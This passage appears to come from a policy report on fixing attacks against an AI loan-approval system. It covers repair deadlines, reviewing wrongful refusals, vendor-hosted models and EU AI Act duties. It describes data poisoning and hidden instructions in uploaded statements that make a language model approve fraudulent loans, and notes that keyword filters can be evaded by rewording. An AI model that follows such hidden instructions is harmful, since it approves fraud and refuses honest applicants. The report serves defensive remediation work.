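If the training data was poisoned, the developer retrains the model without the suspicious records, and the lender looks for applicants who would get a different decision from the new model. This method can miss affected applicants if the developer fails to identify all the poisoned records.

Suppose the search takes three days and finds 400 wrongful refusals. Careful staff need half an hour for each file, or 200 hours in total, so three people working 35 hours a week can finish in about two weeks. Another week for letters, questions and payments brings the total to 24 days, which is within the 30-day limit.

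The review should start before the permanent fix is ready, since staff can decide these cases by hand. Waiting would add 35 days and could leave people without an answer for two months. The lender should start with those who may suffer most, such as an applicant who needs the money for a deposit on a flat.

A new approval may come too late to help, so the lender should also offer to pay costs that the refusal caused, such as higher interest on another loan. It should ask the credit bureau to remove any record that makes the person look riskier to other lenders. The letter should explain that the system made a mistake and what the person can do next, without describing the attack in enough detail for others to copy it.

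The same list should include people whom the interim measure harmed. If the lender lowered its cut-off to 8% for five weeks, it refused about 575 people who would otherwise have received loans. It knows who they are and can reconsider their applications as soon as it restores the old cut-off. The lender has little justification for demanding early repayment from an honest borrower whose loan the system approved because of someone else's attack.

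### Do long clocks excuse delay?

Separate deadlines have a real weakness, because a developer with 45 days may not start work until day 30, and a lender with a working interim measure may stop caring about the flaw. FedRAMP reminds suppliers that its limits are maximums and that they should act much faster, but suppliers can easily ignore the reminder.

Setting a deadline for each step would help more. If the developer has no retrained version ready for the retest by day ten, the lender could lower the maximum loan that the system may approve automatically, and lower it again every week until the version arrives. Both companies would then lose business if the fix were delayed. The testers should also repeat the attack every week while the interim measure is in place. If fraudsters find a way around the measure, the first time limit starts again.

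Short deadlines have the opposite problem of encouraging superficial filters. Suppose the testers report 25 wordings of a hidden sentence that gets files approved, and the developer blocks all 25 by the next day. The same 300 test files now produce no approvals. The testers then write 300 new files with different wordings, and 60 (20%) are approved. If the original rate was 90%, the filter may be an acceptable interim measure, but it is not a permanent fix. As with the regression suite, the testers should keep some variants back for the retest.

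An average repair time can hide both problems. Suppose a developer closes four of ten findings in five days each and leaves the other six open for 100 days. If the lender counts only closed findings, as Verizon seems to have done for its figure, the developer's median repair time is five days. The lender should also record the age of every open finding and let the independent testers decide when a finding is closed.

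### Repairs that change the system

Some repairs are themselves significant changes. The invented lender might stop accepting uploaded statements and ask applicants to let it fetch transactions directly from their banks. This would prevent most forged PDFs, but it would also add a new data supplier, change several features and shut out people who don't want to share access to their accounts. The testers would have to attack the new connection and look for ways to manipulate the transactions, such as having a friend send a monthly transfer labelled "salary".

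If the extra work takes 20 days, the repair takes 55 days and misses the 45-day limit. The lender should then set a later deadline in writing and keep testing the interim measure. Skipping the tests would be worse, because the lender might replace a known flaw with one that nobody has found. The lender could also split the repair by confirming income with employers first and adding the bank connection later.

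Emergency changes need a similar rule. The lender could allow one to go live after a few hours of tests, provided the full tests follow within 14 days. If they don't, the system returns to its previous version with automatic approvals switched off.

### Models that the vendor controls

The lender cannot retrain a language model that another company hosts. It can report the flaw, but the vendor may take 90 days or longer to fix it, or may not consider a hidden instruction a vulnerability. The lender's own deadlines should still apply, because its applicants did not choose the vendor.

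Large customers can pass their deadlines on to suppliers. CISA's directive does not apply directly to contractors, but it tells agencies to review their contracts. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of cloud services that don't follow its new rules by March 2027. A small lender has less influence, but it could still ask its supplier for a security contact, an answer within two working days and notice of any change to the model or its filters. The two should also agree on when either may tell other customers about a finding, because the same attack may work against every lender that uses the model.

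The lender's developer controls everything around the model, so it can give the model images of the pages instead of extracted text, compare the reported salary with the sum of the deposits, or switch to another vendor's model. Switching counts as a significant change and takes time, so a lender that has already tested a second model can respond much faster.

### When no fix exists

Some flaws, such as a language model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, have no known complete fix. A deadline for fixing them completely would only encourage developers to claim falsely that they had done so.

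The lender can often fix its system even if the model keeps the flaw. If it confirms every salary with the employer before it pays out, a hidden sentence may still make the language model accept a false income, but it no longer leads to a loan. The testers should then attack the whole process, including the phone call to the employer. If they can't get a loan on a false income, the lender can reasonably treat the check as a permanent fix, though it must retest whenever the check changes.

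If no such safeguard works, the lender must decide whether to accept the remaining risk or stop using the system for that decision. Someone other than the head of lending should sign the acceptance, and it should expire after perhaps six months. The lender can accept the risk of losing its own $8,000, but it has much less right to accept a risk to applicants, who may never learn that an attack caused their refusal. When a flaw puts applicants at risk, a person should make the decision by default until the developer finds a better solution.

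### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring model, breaks the Act's requirements must immediately take the necessary corrective action. The Act sets no fixed number of days for completing the repair. The developer can make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

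Under Article 26, a lender that deploys the system and has reason to believe its use creates such a risk must inform the developer and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. The lender could therefore have to suspend the system even if it would have preferred manual review.

An authority that finds a breach can set its own deadline. Article 79 limits that deadline to 15 working days, or about three weeks, which is again too short for the 35-day repair. The developer could still comply by withdrawing the system until the new version is ready.

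Article 73 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The developer must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

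A single fraudulent loan would probably not qualify as a serious incident. But the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an attack that caused Spanish-speaking applicants to be refused because of their origin might qualify. While investigating, the developer may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A developer that retrains every week should keep an unchanged copy of the version involved.

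The duties in Articles 20 and 26 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, the same postponed date as the Act's other duties for such systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those were postponed too, so its reporting duty will probably have little effect on lenders before that date. None of these articles requires a lender to reopen past refusals. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, but someone who doesn't know about the attack has little reason to use that right, so the lender itself needs to contact the people affected.
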